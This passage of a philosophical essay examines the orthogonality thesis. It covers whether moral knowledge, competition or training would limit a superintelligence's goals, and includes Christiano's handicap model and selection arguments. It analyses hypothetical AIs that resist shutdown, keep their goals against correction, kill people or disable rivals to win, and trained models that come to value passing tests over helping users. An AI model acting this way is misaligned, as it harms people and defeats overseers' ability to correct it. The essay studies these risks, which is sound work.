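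None of this favours goals that are good for people. "Person", "happiness" and "suffering" are also rough categories, and they are much harder to define than "paperclip". An agent that struggled to translate its goals into a new ontology would be at least as likely to lose a concern for people as a goal of making paperclips. Taylor accepts something close to this, and doubts that present human values could carry over unchanged to a superintelligence.

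Taylor guesses that intelligence and values are about three degrees apart, where ninety would mean that they were independent, but admits that it is unclear what the number means. The arguments about ontology, symmetry, logical induction and duality give reasons to expect some change in values as agents become more intelligent, but not a change as large as Taylor's guess implies. For example, an agent that had translated "paperclip" into terms of quantum fields could still be making paperclips.

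## Would moral knowledge limit an intelligent agent's goals?

The phlogiston maximiser in section 6 learned that the thing it wanted doesn't exist. A paperclip maximiser might instead discover that it is wrong to kill people to make paperclips. If every sufficiently intelligent agent discovered this and changed its goal as a result, intelligence would limit goals far more than memory or consistency does. Myers and Everett suggest in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* that people often assume something similar, without saying so, when they expect more capable machines to be more moral.

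The argument has three premises:

1. There are moral truths, and they don't depend on what anyone thinks.
2. An agent with enough intelligence will discover them.
3. Anyone who fully grasps a moral truth is moved to act on it.

If "moved" means moved strongly enough to give up conflicting goals, it follows that a highly intelligent agent can't keep an immoral goal.

Moral realists accept the first premise. The second requires rejecting moral scepticism, the view that nobody can know moral truths, and believing that intelligence is enough to find them. The third is a form of motivational internalism, the view that judging you ought to do something necessarily gives you some motivation to do it. Externalists think someone could sincerely make that judgement and not care. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and points out that philosophers dispute every part of it.

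In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers. Among specialists in the nature of ethics, about 65 per cent accepted or leaned towards realism and 41 per cent towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27 per cent (0.65 × 0.41) would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the real figure is probably lower.

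The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act. If you believe it will rain, you take an umbrella only if you also want to stay dry. On this theory, the belief that killing is wrong would not stop an agent that had no desire to avoid doing wrong. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) concludes that an intelligent machine will use its intelligence to achieve its goals and won't decide that they are pointless.

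A follower of Hume can still be an internalist by holding that a moral judgement is more like a desire than a belief. On this view, part of judging that killing is wrong is wanting people not to kill. But then an agent couldn't reach that judgement just by discovering facts, so the argument would fail at an earlier step.

### Bostrom's replies

Bostrom says the orthogonality thesis can draw support from Hume's theory but doesn't depend on it. Even if some beliefs motivate an agent by themselves, the agent might have a stronger standing desire. If its moral beliefs motivate it to spare people with a strength of 10, and its desire for paperclips opposes this with a strength of 1,000, it will make the paperclips.

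In his blog post *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality*, John Danaher (2012) doubts that other desires could override a moral belief. He argues that a moral belief gives you a decisive reason to act, so it would motivate you very strongly. But people can believe they have a decisive reason to do something and still not do it, as many smokers who believe they should quit show. Many internalists also accept that other motives can defeat moral ones, as Dung notes. So Bostrom's reply seems good enough for the existence claim, although it allows that moral beliefs might change how agents with weaker desires act.

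Bostrom also suggests that an agent could become extremely intelligent without acquiring the motivating beliefs. Danaher at first objected that having accurate beliefs seems to be part of intelligence. Two years later, in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)*, he took the suggestion more seriously, because an agent may not need true beliefs about everything to get what it wants. He compared this with Alvin Plantinga's argument that natural selection favors traits that aid survival, so it needn't produce minds that reliably form true beliefs.

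A paperclip maximiser that dealt with people would have to know what they think is right and wrong. But it could learn this the way an anthropologist learns a religion, well enough to predict what the worshippers will do, without forming a view on whether their god exists.

A moral realist might argue that an agent able to reason about everything else could reason about ethics too. A machine clever enough to take over the world would know a great deal of mathematics, which people don't learn by observation alone, so it would be odd for it to miss the moral facts. This comparison works only if moral mistakes can be discovered in the way mathematical ones are. A false belief about arithmetic tends to lead to a contradiction or a practical failure, such as a collapsed bridge, but the view that only paperclips matter might lead to neither, and an agent could then examine it indefinitely without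 finding a fault. Perhaps a moral intuition would reveal the mistake, but then the agent would need that intuition as well as the ability to reason.

This is close to Bostrom's suggestion (section 1) that grasping moral facts might require a separate faculty. Someone who sees only in black and white can learn all the physics of light and still not know what red looks like. Similarly, full moral understanding might require something like empathy, even though planning does not.

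The philosopher Peter Railton, drawing partly on evidence about psychopaths, suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethically relevant features of a situation may depend on each other. If so, removing the moral capacity from an intelligent system might seriously damage its other abilities. Dung, who discusses this work, points out that it doesn't make an immoral superintelligence impossible. But it might make one harder to build or less efficient, which would count against the claim that combining intelligence with any goal adds no extra difficulty. This objection requires the damage to come from losing moral motivation rather than moral understanding, since a paperclip maximiser could keep the understanding.

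Bostrom's remaining reply is that someone might build a mind so alien that it has nothing like beliefs or desires, yet still pursues any goal its builders choose. Danaher objects that this does little more than restate the orthogonality thesis. He seems right, because the reply assumes that such a system could pursue any goal, which is what a critic denies. It is also hard to see how a system could plan well without some state that functions as a belief.

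### Is Bostrom's definition of intelligence too convenient?

Bostrom says that Parfit's man, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, might be irrational and still be intelligent. Danaher calls this "a dubious definitional game". He argues that if the man couldn't stay indifferent, it would be because he was good at predicting and planning. Danaher had argued in his doctoral work that moral facts are built out of instrumental rationality, so he has reason to expect skill at planning to bring some moral knowledge with it. But he leaves open whether an intelligent agent could be indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays.

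Danaher is right that a definition can't settle how skilled planning affects strange desires. But the man in section 5 used good planning to protect his indifference. To show that skill alone would remove this indifference, a critic would have to find a mistake in prediction or planning that it causes.

Armstrong mentions the philosopher Alan Gewirth's more ambitious attempt to derive morality from agency. Roughly, Gewirth argued that every agent must claim a right to the freedom and well-being it needs in order to act, and that consistency then requires it to grant all other agents the same right. A paperclip maximiser could reject the first step. It wants to be free because it would make fewer paperclips in captivity, but it needn't think that anybody owes it freedom. If it claims no rights for itself, it can consistently ignore the rights of others.

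Further thought might also lead an agent away from morality. Danaher considers the possibility that nihilism is true and becomes more obvious as intelligence increases. He thinks an agent that recognized this could have no ultimate goal, though it could have any lesser goal. If Hume was right, even this limit would not hold, because an agent could believe that nothing is worth pursuing and still want paperclips.

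### The Go player that could think about anything

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that people who worry about superintelligence rely on two meanings of "intelligence". They think the orthogonality thesis is true of instrumental intelligence, the ability to pursue a given goal. But they argue that a machine that could escape human control would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask what matters. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. They see no reason why a machine with this ability couldn't step back from its final goal too. People do this and sometimes change their goals as a result.

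Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent program that plays Go. According to the usual story, it can work out that it won't win if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. They ask why it couldn't also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go, or that it is better to keep a promise than to break one. The line between the thoughts it can have and those it can't looks arbitrary to them.

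Häggström replies that the program can consider any claim that a human can, but won't necessarily accept it. A more intelligent agent is less likely to accept a false claim, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then keeping a promise is no better than breaking it when the number of wins is the same, and an intelligent program will recognize this. If "better" means "leads to more pleasure and less suffering", the program may well agree that keeping promises is better, but it will carry on as before because its only goal is to win.

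A commenter on *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, an online discussion that included the two critics, suggests a way to imagine being such a program. Suppose you are certain that you live in a simulation and that everyone you meet is an unconscious character in it. The real human race, including your children, is in a secret prison. They will all go free if White wins a certain game of Go, and be tortured for ever if Black wins. You would bribe Black's player to lose without hesitation. If someone told you that some things are more important than a game of Go, you would understand the remark and ignore it. You would be acting on an ordinary concern because of a bizarre belief. The program doesn't need such a belief, because its concern is itself bizarre.

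Müller and Cannon say that a defender of orthogonality must hold that intelligent agents can't reflect on their goals, don't reflect on them, never revise them, or revise them without acting on the new ones. They think evidence from humans counts against all four options. Häggström accepts that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal and might sometimes do so. But he argues that it would judge other goals by its current one, so goal-content integrity would nearly always lead it to keep that goal, however thoroughly it reflected.

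Häggström himself points out a weakness in this reply. He told Lindenfors that an AI which dropped paperclips for a worthier goal had never simply been a paperclip maximiser (section 4). That assumes an intelligent agent can hold such a goal stably, but if the argument from moral truth is right, it can't. So goal-content integrity shows what an agent moved only by its present goal would do, but it can't rule out that moral knowledge moves agents in some other way.

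### Knowing what is right without caring

The orthogonality thesis is compatible with some goals being better than others. In the same discussion, a moral realist accepted that an AI might find out that making paperclips is wrong, but asked why this should change its behaviour. The thesis is that intelligence can go with any goal, not that it can go with any belief about ethics.

Dung argues that a superintelligence might be the world's best writer of ethics papers and still want only paperclips. It would have a reason to keep that goal, since changing it would probably lead to fewer paperclips. People do revise their goals, but Dung suggests that an AI's final goal may be more like our need for food and oxygen, which we don't reason ourselves out of. Alternatively, AIs may just be less open to revising their goals than humans are.

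Dung argues that internalism only appears to close the gap between knowing what is right and caring about it, because it is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. Strict internalists don't deny that a professor of ethics could give excellent moral advice and feel no inclination to follow it. They say that such a professor isn't sincerely judging that anything is wrong, and is either using the words without meaning them or missing the concept. Dung finds it "not comforting" that they would have to say the same of a machine that said killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips.

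The argument from moral truth therefore depends on what "grasp" means. If grasping a moral truth means being able to answer any question about it, intelligence is probably enough to grasp it, but nothing guarantees that the agent will care. If grasping the truth includes caring about it, an agent that grasps it will certainly be moved, but we no longer have a reason to think that intelligence is enough to grasp it.

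A moral realist might say that an agent can't know some things without caring about them. Perhaps nobody who has been in agony can fully know how bad it was and be indifferent to it. But this would only give an agent a reason to care about its own agony, and the realist would need a further argument to extend that to other people's. The agent might also never have felt pain, and it isn't clear that this would make it worse at planning.

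According to Dung, a critic needs to show that an agent must have particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities. Dung sees some evidence against such a requirement in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it. Researchers can train a system to be very good at collecting almost any reward, if the reward doesn't come too rarely. Some programs have learned to circle endlessly in a video game because this earned points. Dung leaves open whether such arbitrary rewards could also produce an agent that is good at a wide range of real-world tasks.

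### Could moral knowledge limit only some agents?

Many internalists accept only a conditional version of their view, in which moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal, or who are rational in some practical sense. On that version, moral knowledge would limit the goals only of agents that meet the condition. A digital copy of a kind person's brain might be unable to keep making paperclips in ways that harmed everyone once it recognised that this was wrong, while an AI written from scratch might recognise the same thing and continue.

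Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, describes a machine that might meet a condition like this. Lu would credit an AI with an ethics of its own if it could derive moral principles by reasoning, intend to act on them, and revise them when it found inconsistencies. Such a machine might well respond to a moral argument. But Lu lists the intention to act on moral principles separately from the reasoning, and an intelligent machine might have only the reasoning.

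A limit of this kind is compatible with the orthogonality thesis. The existence claim requires only one possible agent for each goal, and that agent can lack empathy or human-like concepts. The limit would be strong if no agent could be highly intelligent without the faculty that makes it care, so Railton's suggestion deserves more attention than most of the arguments about internalism.

Reflection might also lead agents to several different goals. Häggström, crediting Armstrong with the idea, pictures an agent's goal as a point that moves as the agent reflects. The point could come to rest almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, but in only one place if the Moral Realism Tall Order is true. The number of possible resting places could also be somewhere in between. In the online discussion, a commenter imagines an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist who both become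 much more intelligent. Neither changes sides, because each prefers their country for reasons of history, not logic. Other combinations of values might not survive reflection. Having only a few resting places would seriously limit agents' goals, but an agent's starting point would still affect where it ended up.

### Why the full version would overturn the thesis

The full version of the argument is that no highly intelligent agent can keep an immoral goal, which would be more than a weak constraint. Limited memory excludes goals too long for anyone to write down, and a desire to be stupid is rare. But moral knowledge would exclude the paperclip maximiser, whose goal is short, consistent and unrelated to its own mind. It would probably also exclude single-minded devotion to calculating pi, if the computers needed materials that people depend on. It would have the greatest effect on the most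 intelligent agents, which matter most to Bostrom.

Morality might still permit many different goals. Two superintelligences could respect everyone's rights but otherwise pursue different goals, such as counting blades of grass or composing operas. But we could no longer say that more or less any final goal can go with high intelligence.

A defender could say that the existence claim is true if an agent pursues paperclips for even a moment before learning that it shouldn't. As argued in section 1, that would make the claim nearly trivial. But much would depend on how long the agent pursued them. One commenter imagines a machine that destroys all life to study Go, and doesn't ask whether Go matters until 30 million years after it has proved every theorem about the game.

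Anyone defending the full version also has to explain why nobody, not even the determined designers in section 1, could prevent the change. Armstrong lists distinguished scientists whose ethics ranged from humanitarian to murderous, which suggests that intelligence has no strong effect on human morals, but this is only mild evidence about minds far more intelligent than any human's.

Häggström is sceptical of the Moral Realism Tall Order but thinks we should give it some probability, which would slightly lower our estimate of the danger from AI. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)*, Danaher is drawn to some version of the argument from moral belief but recommends that we proceed "as if" the orthogonality thesis were true, because the philosophy is so uncertain and the stakes are so high.

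Even if the argument succeeded, it might not protect us. Häggström recalls a possibility that Bostrom discusses in his book, that the true morality requires only producing as much pleasure as possible. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so a perfectly moral superintelligence would then have a reason to turn us into something that feels more pleasure per kilogram.

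## Do some goals put an intelligent agent at a disadvantage?

Even if moral knowledge never stops a paperclip maximiser, its goal might make it slower or weaker than agents that want something else. Yudkowsky disagrees, holding that an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake faces no difficulty beyond that of making them.

His argument starts with the aliens in section 1 who pay people for paperclips. Which plans yield the most paperclips is a question of fact, and the answer doesn't depend on why anyone is asking. So an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake should plan just as well as the people who want the money.

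A possible objection is that this sort of argument would also show that a highly intelligent agent could believe that 2 + 2 = 5. Arbital answers that the cases differ, because a false belief about arithmetic puts an agent at a disadvantage. Whatever its goal, the agent would order the wrong number of bolts and misjudge the load on a bridge, whereas a preference for paperclips causes no errors of this kind.

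Another worry is that an agent interested only in paperclips would never study electromagnetism, and so would fall behind a more curious rival. Arbital replies that anyone who says this is claiming to know a better way of making paperclips than the agent does. If studying electromagnetism leads to more paperclips, a competent agent can see that as well as we can. This is convincing when the benefits are foreseeable. Some discoveries turn out to be useful in ways nobody could have foreseen, but an agent can learn from history that this happens and set aside part of its research for open-ended exploration.

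The example of the aliens has a more serious gap. It suggests that an agent who wants paperclips can make them as well as one who wants the money, but it doesn't compare either of them with an agent that wants something more convenient. A paperclip maximiser could therefore be as good as anyone at making paperclips and still lose a contest for resources to an agent that wanted only resources. Yudkowsky's proposed test does make that comparison, since it requires that a paperclip maximiser could be about 95 per cent as efficient as any other agent with the same resources.

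### Christiano's doubts

In the comments on Arbital, Christiano described several ways in which a goal might put an agent at a disadvantage. One is that a powerful agent may contain many internal processes, some of which may become good at spreading themselves instead of serving the agent's goal, much as a department in a large company may work mainly to increase its own budget. Preventing this takes constant effort. Without that effort, a paperclip maximiser will fill up with processes that don't help it make paperclips. An agent that only wants to expand its influence could perhaps skip this effort and let its character change in whatever way helped it grow.

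Goals about sense data may also take less computation to pursue than goals about the world, because an agent that wants diamonds must work out whether its sensors are detecting real ones. If this always took 10 per cent of its computing power, however powerful it became, the agent would remain less efficient than one with a goal about sense data.

Christiano's third doubt concerns how information about a goal reaches the parts of a system that act on it. Suppose a system and each of its parts devote a billionth of their storage to the goal. If the goal takes a million bits, the smallest part that can hold it has 10^15 bits of storage, or about 125 terabytes. If the goal takes only 100 bits, a part with 12.5 gigabytes can hold it. Smaller parts have to work without the full goal. They could carry a short reference to it, like the envelope in section 2, but even the reference may be longer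 than the simplest goals. A system with a complicated goal would therefore have to do slightly more work to keep its parts working toward that goal.

Christiano offered these as possibilities and thought the general lack of understanding mattered more than any of them. He would not have been confident in the thesis even if he had thought of no counterexamples. This seems reasonable, because the argument for the thesis depends heavily on nobody having found a reason for it to fail.

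If the claim fails, Christiano thinks it is much more likely to fail for human values than for paperclips. That fits his examples, since human values take longer to describe than paperclips and are mostly about the world, not about anyone's sensors. He thinks most of the plausible ways for the orthogonality thesis to be false would be bad news, "perhaps very bad news", whereas people who hope it is false usually hope that kindness has some advantage.

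### How much of an agent's work depends on its final goal?

Most of an intelligent agent's work is the same whatever its final goal, which is the best reply to the first and third doubts. Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* argues this by comparing a paperclip maximiser with an agent that wants to hoard matter for its own sake. Both need to explore space, so both build probes. To build a probe, they need titanium in one place, so they lay rails for a cart, and to lay the rails they move a lever.

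At every stage, the agent has to avoid spoiling its later plans. It mustn't melt down the probe's engine to make rails, for example. Any competent agent checks for this sort of mistake all the time, even to walk across a room without tangling its legs. The paperclip maximiser must also check that it can still turn the matter into paperclips. If designing the probes takes 1,000 hours and this check takes one, the extra work is 0.1 per cent.

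The part of the agent that lays rails also doesn't usually need information about paperclips. The agent has to consult its final goal only when a choice could have large, distant effects, such as whether to build a separate superintelligence that cares only about laying rails. This partly answers Christiano's doubt about spreading information through a system.

Arbital also doubts that internal disorder saves effort. Programmers could build a chess program out of competing parts, one of which always protects the queen while another always tries to control the centre. The best programs don't work like this, because a winning move often requires sacrificing one of those aims. An agent that wanted influence would have the same problem if its parts each pursued their own growth. But an influence-seeking agent might still save effort when it builds a successor, because it could accept almost any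 goal in a successor that was powerful, whereas a paperclip maximiser would have to make sure that its successor wanted paperclips.

Some goals may need more checking than others. Arbital considers an agent that wants people to flourish and must therefore check that none of its computations can suffer. Suppose these checks increase the computation it needs by 5 per cent. The agent should still do them, because helpers that hoard resources and never give them back are useless to it, however little computation they use. This explains why the agent would accept the extra computation, but not how it would keep up with rivals that avoid it.

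### What a 5 per cent handicap does

Christiano used a toy model to estimate how much such a handicap would matter. Two projects race to take over the world, and the more productive one wins. One project is typically 5 per cent less productive than the other. Productivity also varies with luck, and he assumes that it follows a log-normal distribution with a standard deviation of a factor of two, so about two-thirds of projects fall between half and twice the typical figure.

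To find its chance of winning, we compare logarithms. The handicap is ln 0.95 ≈ −0.051. Each project's logarithm has a standard deviation of ln 2 ≈ 0.693, so the difference between two independent projects has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.693 ≈ 0.98. The handicapped project wins with probability

Φ(−0.051 / 0.98) ≈ Φ(−0.052) ≈ 48 per cent,

where Φ is the bell-curve function from section 5. Luck matters so much more than the handicap that the race is nearly even.

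A longer race gives luck more chance to average out. If each project has fresh luck in each of n periods, and the one with the higher average logarithm wins, the probability becomes Φ(−0.052 × √n). Christiano gives only the figure for a single period, but the others follow from his assumptions:

| Independent periods | Handicapped project's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48% |
| 10 | 43% |
| 100 | 30% |
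| 1,000 | 5% |

The table assumes that luck is independent from one period to the next. If one project has better founders throughout, its advantage doesn't average out, and the handicapped project's chance stays at 48 per cent however long the race lasts. The model also assumes that the handicap never changes and that the winner takes everything. Christiano thinks such a race is the best case for an inefficient project, since a lucky start can win the whole prize.

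The handicap matters more when there are more competitors, because the winner then has to be exceptional. Against one rival, it reduces the project's chance of winning from 50 per cent to 48 per cent, a relative drop of about 4 per cent. Against 99 rivals, it reduces the chance from 1 in 100 to roughly 1 in 120, a relative drop of about 17 per cent.

Christiano called the prospect "regrettable but far from catastrophic". Taking his other views into account, he guessed that the overall loss might be tenths of a per cent, and he hoped that even slight coordination between projects could avoid it. He worried more about large losses that people mistake for moderate ones. He wrote that it is easy to argue sloppily that one approach to AI is 10 per cent as effective as another when the true figure is 0.0001 per cent. In a single-period race, a project with a tenth of its rival's productivity would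 still win about once in 100 attempts, while one with a millionth would essentially never win.

### Land's view that intelligence is the only real goal

The philosopher Nick Land (section 6) goes much further than Christiano. Omohundro listed drives that almost any goal would give an intelligent agent, including self-preservation, efficiency, creativity and resource acquisition. Land claims that these drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes" (quoted in Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys*), while most people in this debate treat them as means to whatever the agent wants. Land considers the drive to become more intelligent the most important of them, so he expects goals to converge on intelligence itself.

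Land's evidence is that nature has never produced a final goal except by exaggerating a means. Pollack finds this plausible, since our sense of justice and our love for others may have evolved because they helped our ancestors spread their genes. But Land also claims that any search for purposes outside nature is hopeless, which Pollack calls a statement of faith.

Even if Land is right about where goals come from, his conclusion doesn't follow. Parental love may have begun as a means of spreading genes, but people who adopt children love them without expecting any benefit to their genes. That love has become a final goal, and it isn't a goal of becoming more intelligent. If final goals in nature come from exaggerated means, many different ones seem to have developed this way.

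In Land's version of the story about Gandhi's pill, the pill would make Gandhi far more intelligent but might also change his values in ways he couldn't predict without taking it. Land thinks refusing the pill is self-defeating, because we shouldn't trust anything more than intelligence.

A paperclip maximiser could decide whether to take the pill without trusting intelligence above everything. Suppose it expects to make 1,000 paperclips if it refuses. If it accepts, it will make 10,000 if its goal survives and none if it doesn't. It should accept if its goal has more than a 10 per cent chance of surviving, unless it can find a safer way to become cleverer. Even if the goal had a 90 per cent chance of surviving each pill, it would survive ten pills only about 35 per cent of the time. So an agent might sensibly risk its goal to become more intelligent, but the story gives no reason to expect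 the new goal to be intelligence itself.

### The argument from competition

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), an essay by the pseudonymous lumpenspace on the forum LessWrong, restates Land's view as a claim about which agents survive. It accepts that very strange minds are possible and that intelligence doesn't bring human morality with it. But it argues that among competing, self-improving agents, those that care about intelligence and keeping their options open will tend to beat those that don't.

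According to lumpenspace, a paperclip maximiser has to do extra work that these rivals avoid. While defending itself, it has to keep translating "paperclip" as its understanding of physics changes (section 6) and reject changes to its own motives that would make it more adaptable.

Even a small burden can be decisive if it compounds. Suppose two agents start with equal resources, but one grows by 100 per cent a year and the other, a paperclip maximiser, by 95 per cent. The paperclip maximiser has about 8 per cent as much as its rival after 100 years and 0.6 per cent after 200. The disadvantage is much worse here than in Christiano's race because luck plays no part and the competition has no end point.

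Anthony Berglas gives a starker version of the argument in *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*. He imagines several superintelligences that all make paperclips, until an error deletes the goal from one of them. That one no longer wastes resources on paperclips, so it gradually displaces the others. Berglas compares giving an AI a goal to balancing a pencil on its point. The pencil may stay up for a long time, but it won't stand up again once it falls. He concludes that every agent's only ultimate goal is to exist.

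Berglas treats what selection favours and what an agent wants as the same thing, but they differ in humans (section 6). Still, selection could eliminate paperclip maximisers without giving the survivors any particular desire, so this objection is not enough to answer his argument.

A patient paperclip maximiser would do better to put off making paperclips until it was safe from dangerous rivals. If it spent a tenth of its resources on paperclips each year and doubled the rest, after 50 years it would have about half a per cent of the resources it would have had if it had made none. While it waited, it could invest as heavily as Berglas's survivor, though it would still have to spend some resources on protecting and checking its goal. That may take very little.

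Waiting to make paperclips works only if the competition eventually ends. As lumpenspace points out, a system that fills the universe with paperclips has stopped improving, and better systems may then overrun it. If there are always rivals, a sensible paperclip maximiser never makes a paperclip and always behaves like an agent that wants influence. On Dennett's account of goals, we would then have little reason to say that it wants paperclips.

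Berglas's accident also seems easier to prevent than he suggests. Suppose an AI's goal is written out explicitly and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. If the AI keeps three copies and goes by the majority, the chance that it reads a given bit wrongly falls to about three in a trillion, provided the errors are independent. Natural selection needs variation, and agents that copied their goals this carefully would have goals that varied very little. But this is harder to do with a neural network, whose goal may be spread across the same weights it uses to think.

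Lumpenspace cites human beings as evidence that goals change as intelligence grows. Our ancestors' urge to explore the next valley has become a desire to map the radiation left over from the Big Bang, and the pursuit of status has produced rockets and higher mathematics. These are good examples of simple drives growing into something broader, but they are weaker evidence that goals converge on intelligence. Lumpenspace acknowledges that the same species built Las Vegas, which suggests that people also use their intelligence to satisfy simple drives.

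### What if one agent wins?

A paperclip maximiser might gain a decisive lead and disable everyone else. It could then make paperclips with no competitors left to eliminate it. It would only have to win once, and in Christiano's model a 5 per cent handicap hardly affects its chance of doing so. If its goal still wasted 5 per cent of its resources after it had won, it would achieve 95 per cent as much.

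lumpenspace regards this as the strongest objection, and replies that a dominant agent can't retire. It has to repair itself, keep its descendants under control and look out for threats that it can't fully predict. All of this takes a great deal of intelligence. But the paperclip maximiser has every reason to supply that intelligence, since losing control would mean fewer paperclips. The need to stay clever is an argument against an agent that wants to be stupid, and not against one that wants paperclips.

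The reply is stronger if the competition happens inside the agent. An empire with no foreign enemies can still fall apart, and Christiano's self-spreading processes might break up a mind in a similar way. To prevent this, a dominant agent would need to keep its parts under control indefinitely. The proofs about self-modification in section 3 give some reason to think it could, though they rely on strong assumptions.

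The essay also argues that an agent clever enough to conquer the world would notice that its goal was an accident of training. It probably would, but learning where a goal came from gives an agent no reason to drop it unless it already cares about having goals with a better origin.

### Would competition favour intelligence?

Competition favours whatever spreads, which needn't be the most intelligent agent. A commenter on *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* gives the example of ants, which are very successful because they fit their surroundings well. Software can copy itself using few resources, and could take useful mechanisms from its rivals far more reliably than animals can. The commenter suggests that this might favour huge numbers of simple, quickly changing agents over a few very clever ones.

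The outcome depends on how many resources intelligence uses. If a clever agent is 100 times as good at acquiring resources as a simple one but needs 1,000 times as many to run, the simple agents gain ten times as much for the same resources spent. lumpenspace replies that ants aren't competing with us for control of the universe, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. The reply is right about ants, but it assumes that the clever agents will notice the threat and be able to act in time, and bacteria have survived a long campaign against them by humans, who are much more intelligent.

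So competition might move agents away from intelligence as well as from making paperclips. This would be a problem for Land, whose argument depends on the survivors becoming more intelligent. It would not help the paperclip maximiser, or support the hope that the survivors will care about people.

lumpenspace names several observations that would count against the essay's view. One is that agents which optimise for intelligence routinely lose to agents with narrow, rigid goals in complicated environments. Another is that increasingly capable models keep exactly the goals of their training as their understanding of the world changes. These are useful commitments, because arguments about the distant future seldom come with anything that one could check sooner.

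### What can exist and what survives

The orthogonality thesis concerns only which agents are possible (section 1), so the argument from competition may not bear on it. Few defenders of the thesis would deny that competition favours some goals over others. lumpenspace calls the claim under attack "empirical orthogonality", the view that arbitrary goals are still a plausible outcome after realistic training, self-modification and competition. Someone could reject that claim and still accept Bostrom's thesis.

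People do sometimes defend the modest claim that unfriendly AI is possible and then write as though they had shown that it was likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes advocates of AI safety for this, and lumpenspace's criticism of anyone who does it is fair. But lumpenspace's essay goes too far in suggesting that arguments for catastrophe usually depend on a superintelligence with a stupid goal. A superintelligence that wanted only to become more intelligent could be just as dangerous, and lumpenspace agrees that it might not care whether we survive.

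None of these arguments refutes the existence claim. A paperclip maximiser that loses to its rivals after 200 years would still have been an intelligent agent with that goal until then, and neither Christiano nor lumpenspace argues that the disadvantage is large enough to rule out high intelligence.

Christiano's doubts apply to the claim that an agent's goal puts it at no extra disadvantage, though how far depends on the comparison. If we compare a paperclip maximiser with someone whom aliens pay to make paperclips, most of the disadvantages cancel out, because the paid worker has them too. If we compare it with every possible rival, as in Yudkowsky's 95 per cent test, a permanent 1 per cent disadvantage would make the strict claim false, but the paperclip maximiser would still pass the test. The strict claim is probably false, because it would be surprising if no goal put an agent at even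 a slight disadvantage. It is still unclear whether the differences are a fraction of a per cent or large enough to decide who wins.

The any-environment claim is harder to defend. Section 4 described agents that gave up their goals to please powerful neighbours, but competition can also eliminate an agent that keeps its goals. If its rivals grow faster than it does every year and nothing limits them, any lasting disadvantage will eventually eliminate it. Such an environment would work against a very wide range of goals, and concern for human beings would probably be among the first to disappear.

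## Do these limits matter for the AI systems being built now?

Somebody could have written the paperclip maximiser's goal separately from the rest of its code. Today's most capable systems are large language models, and nobody writes their goals this way. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human text, then reward it for answers that people or automatic graders prefer. The same training produces both its abilities and whatever values it has.

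This raises a different question from Bostrom's. Suppose a school teaches both Latin and rowing. The pupils who know the most Latin will tend to be the best rowers, because they have been there longest, but a pupil could learn either without the other. Ability and values could likewise be correlated in trained systems because the same training shapes both, without either limiting the other. To find out whether one limits the other, we need to change the training and see what happens to the correlation.

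### How training ties goals to ability

Reward can strengthen a skill and a motive together. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, describes a model as having several motives it might act on in a task. If one of them leads to highly rewarded behaviour, the model gets better at that behaviour and more likely to act on that motive again. For example, a model might write code to help the user or to pass the tests. If the second motive earns slightly more reward, training will make the model both better at passing tests and more inclined to care about passing them.

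Some goals are also much easier to train for than others. Suppose a designer wants an agent that can win a long video game. Winning takes 20 steps in the right order, and an untrained agent has a one-in-ten chance of stumbling on each. If the only reward is for winning, the agent would earn it about once in 10^20 attempts, so it learns nothing. The designer therefore rewards the early steps too, such as finding new materials. The agent then plays far better, but collecting materials may become a goal in itself.

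Among agents trained like this, the skilled ones will tend to care about collecting. But the designer could phase out the early rewards once the agent could win, and might then get an equally skilled agent that cared only about winning. So the training method makes some combinations of skill and goal unlikely, but still possible.

### Do language models escape the thesis?

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (section 6), Francis Heylighen argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, because they learn knowledge and values together. People usually write things they expect their readers to find acceptable, so a model that learns to predict the next word learns what people approve of as well as what they know. For example, it will almost certainly continue "Killing innocent people is" with something like "morally wrong" rather than "OK".

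Heylighen applies this to a model asked to maximise paperclip production. It would build a plan from steps that seem plausible given its training data. He says the probability that the plan would include using human flesh as a raw material is zero, because nothing in that data suggests doing so, except perhaps commentaries on Bostrom's example.

Heylighen also argues that an agent with a single fixed goal would face the frame problem, meaning that it could not examine everything that might turn out to be relevant. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns faces 30^60 ≈ 4 × 10^88 sequences. A 500-word answer from a 10,000-word vocabulary could take 10^2000 forms. No computer could score all of these against a utility function. Language models avoid the problem by evaluating only plausible continuations, and human values are part of how they determine what is plausible.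 He concludes that forcing a model to pursue only paperclips would make it less intelligent, even at making paperclips.

Chess is an awkward example for this argument. The best chess programs pursue only a good result, and they beat every human player. They estimate how promising a position is and ignore most of the bad moves, so they don't have to examine 4 × 10^88 sequences. An agent does need some way to pick out what is relevant, but this can serve a single fixed goal. Heylighen could reply that chess is a tiny, closed world, but he would then need to explain why such estimates stop working in a larger one.

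The argument about human text also overlooks how much of that text describes crime. Heylighen says the texts are highly unlikely to include criminal plans to commit murder or steal property, but crime novels, court records and history books contain many such plans. To predict text well, a model has to predict what villains say. If the sentence began "The tyrant assured his generals that killing innocent people is", a good model would predict a different ending. So the training gives a model the ability to express many sets of values and a tendency to express the most common ones. Different training could change that tendency.

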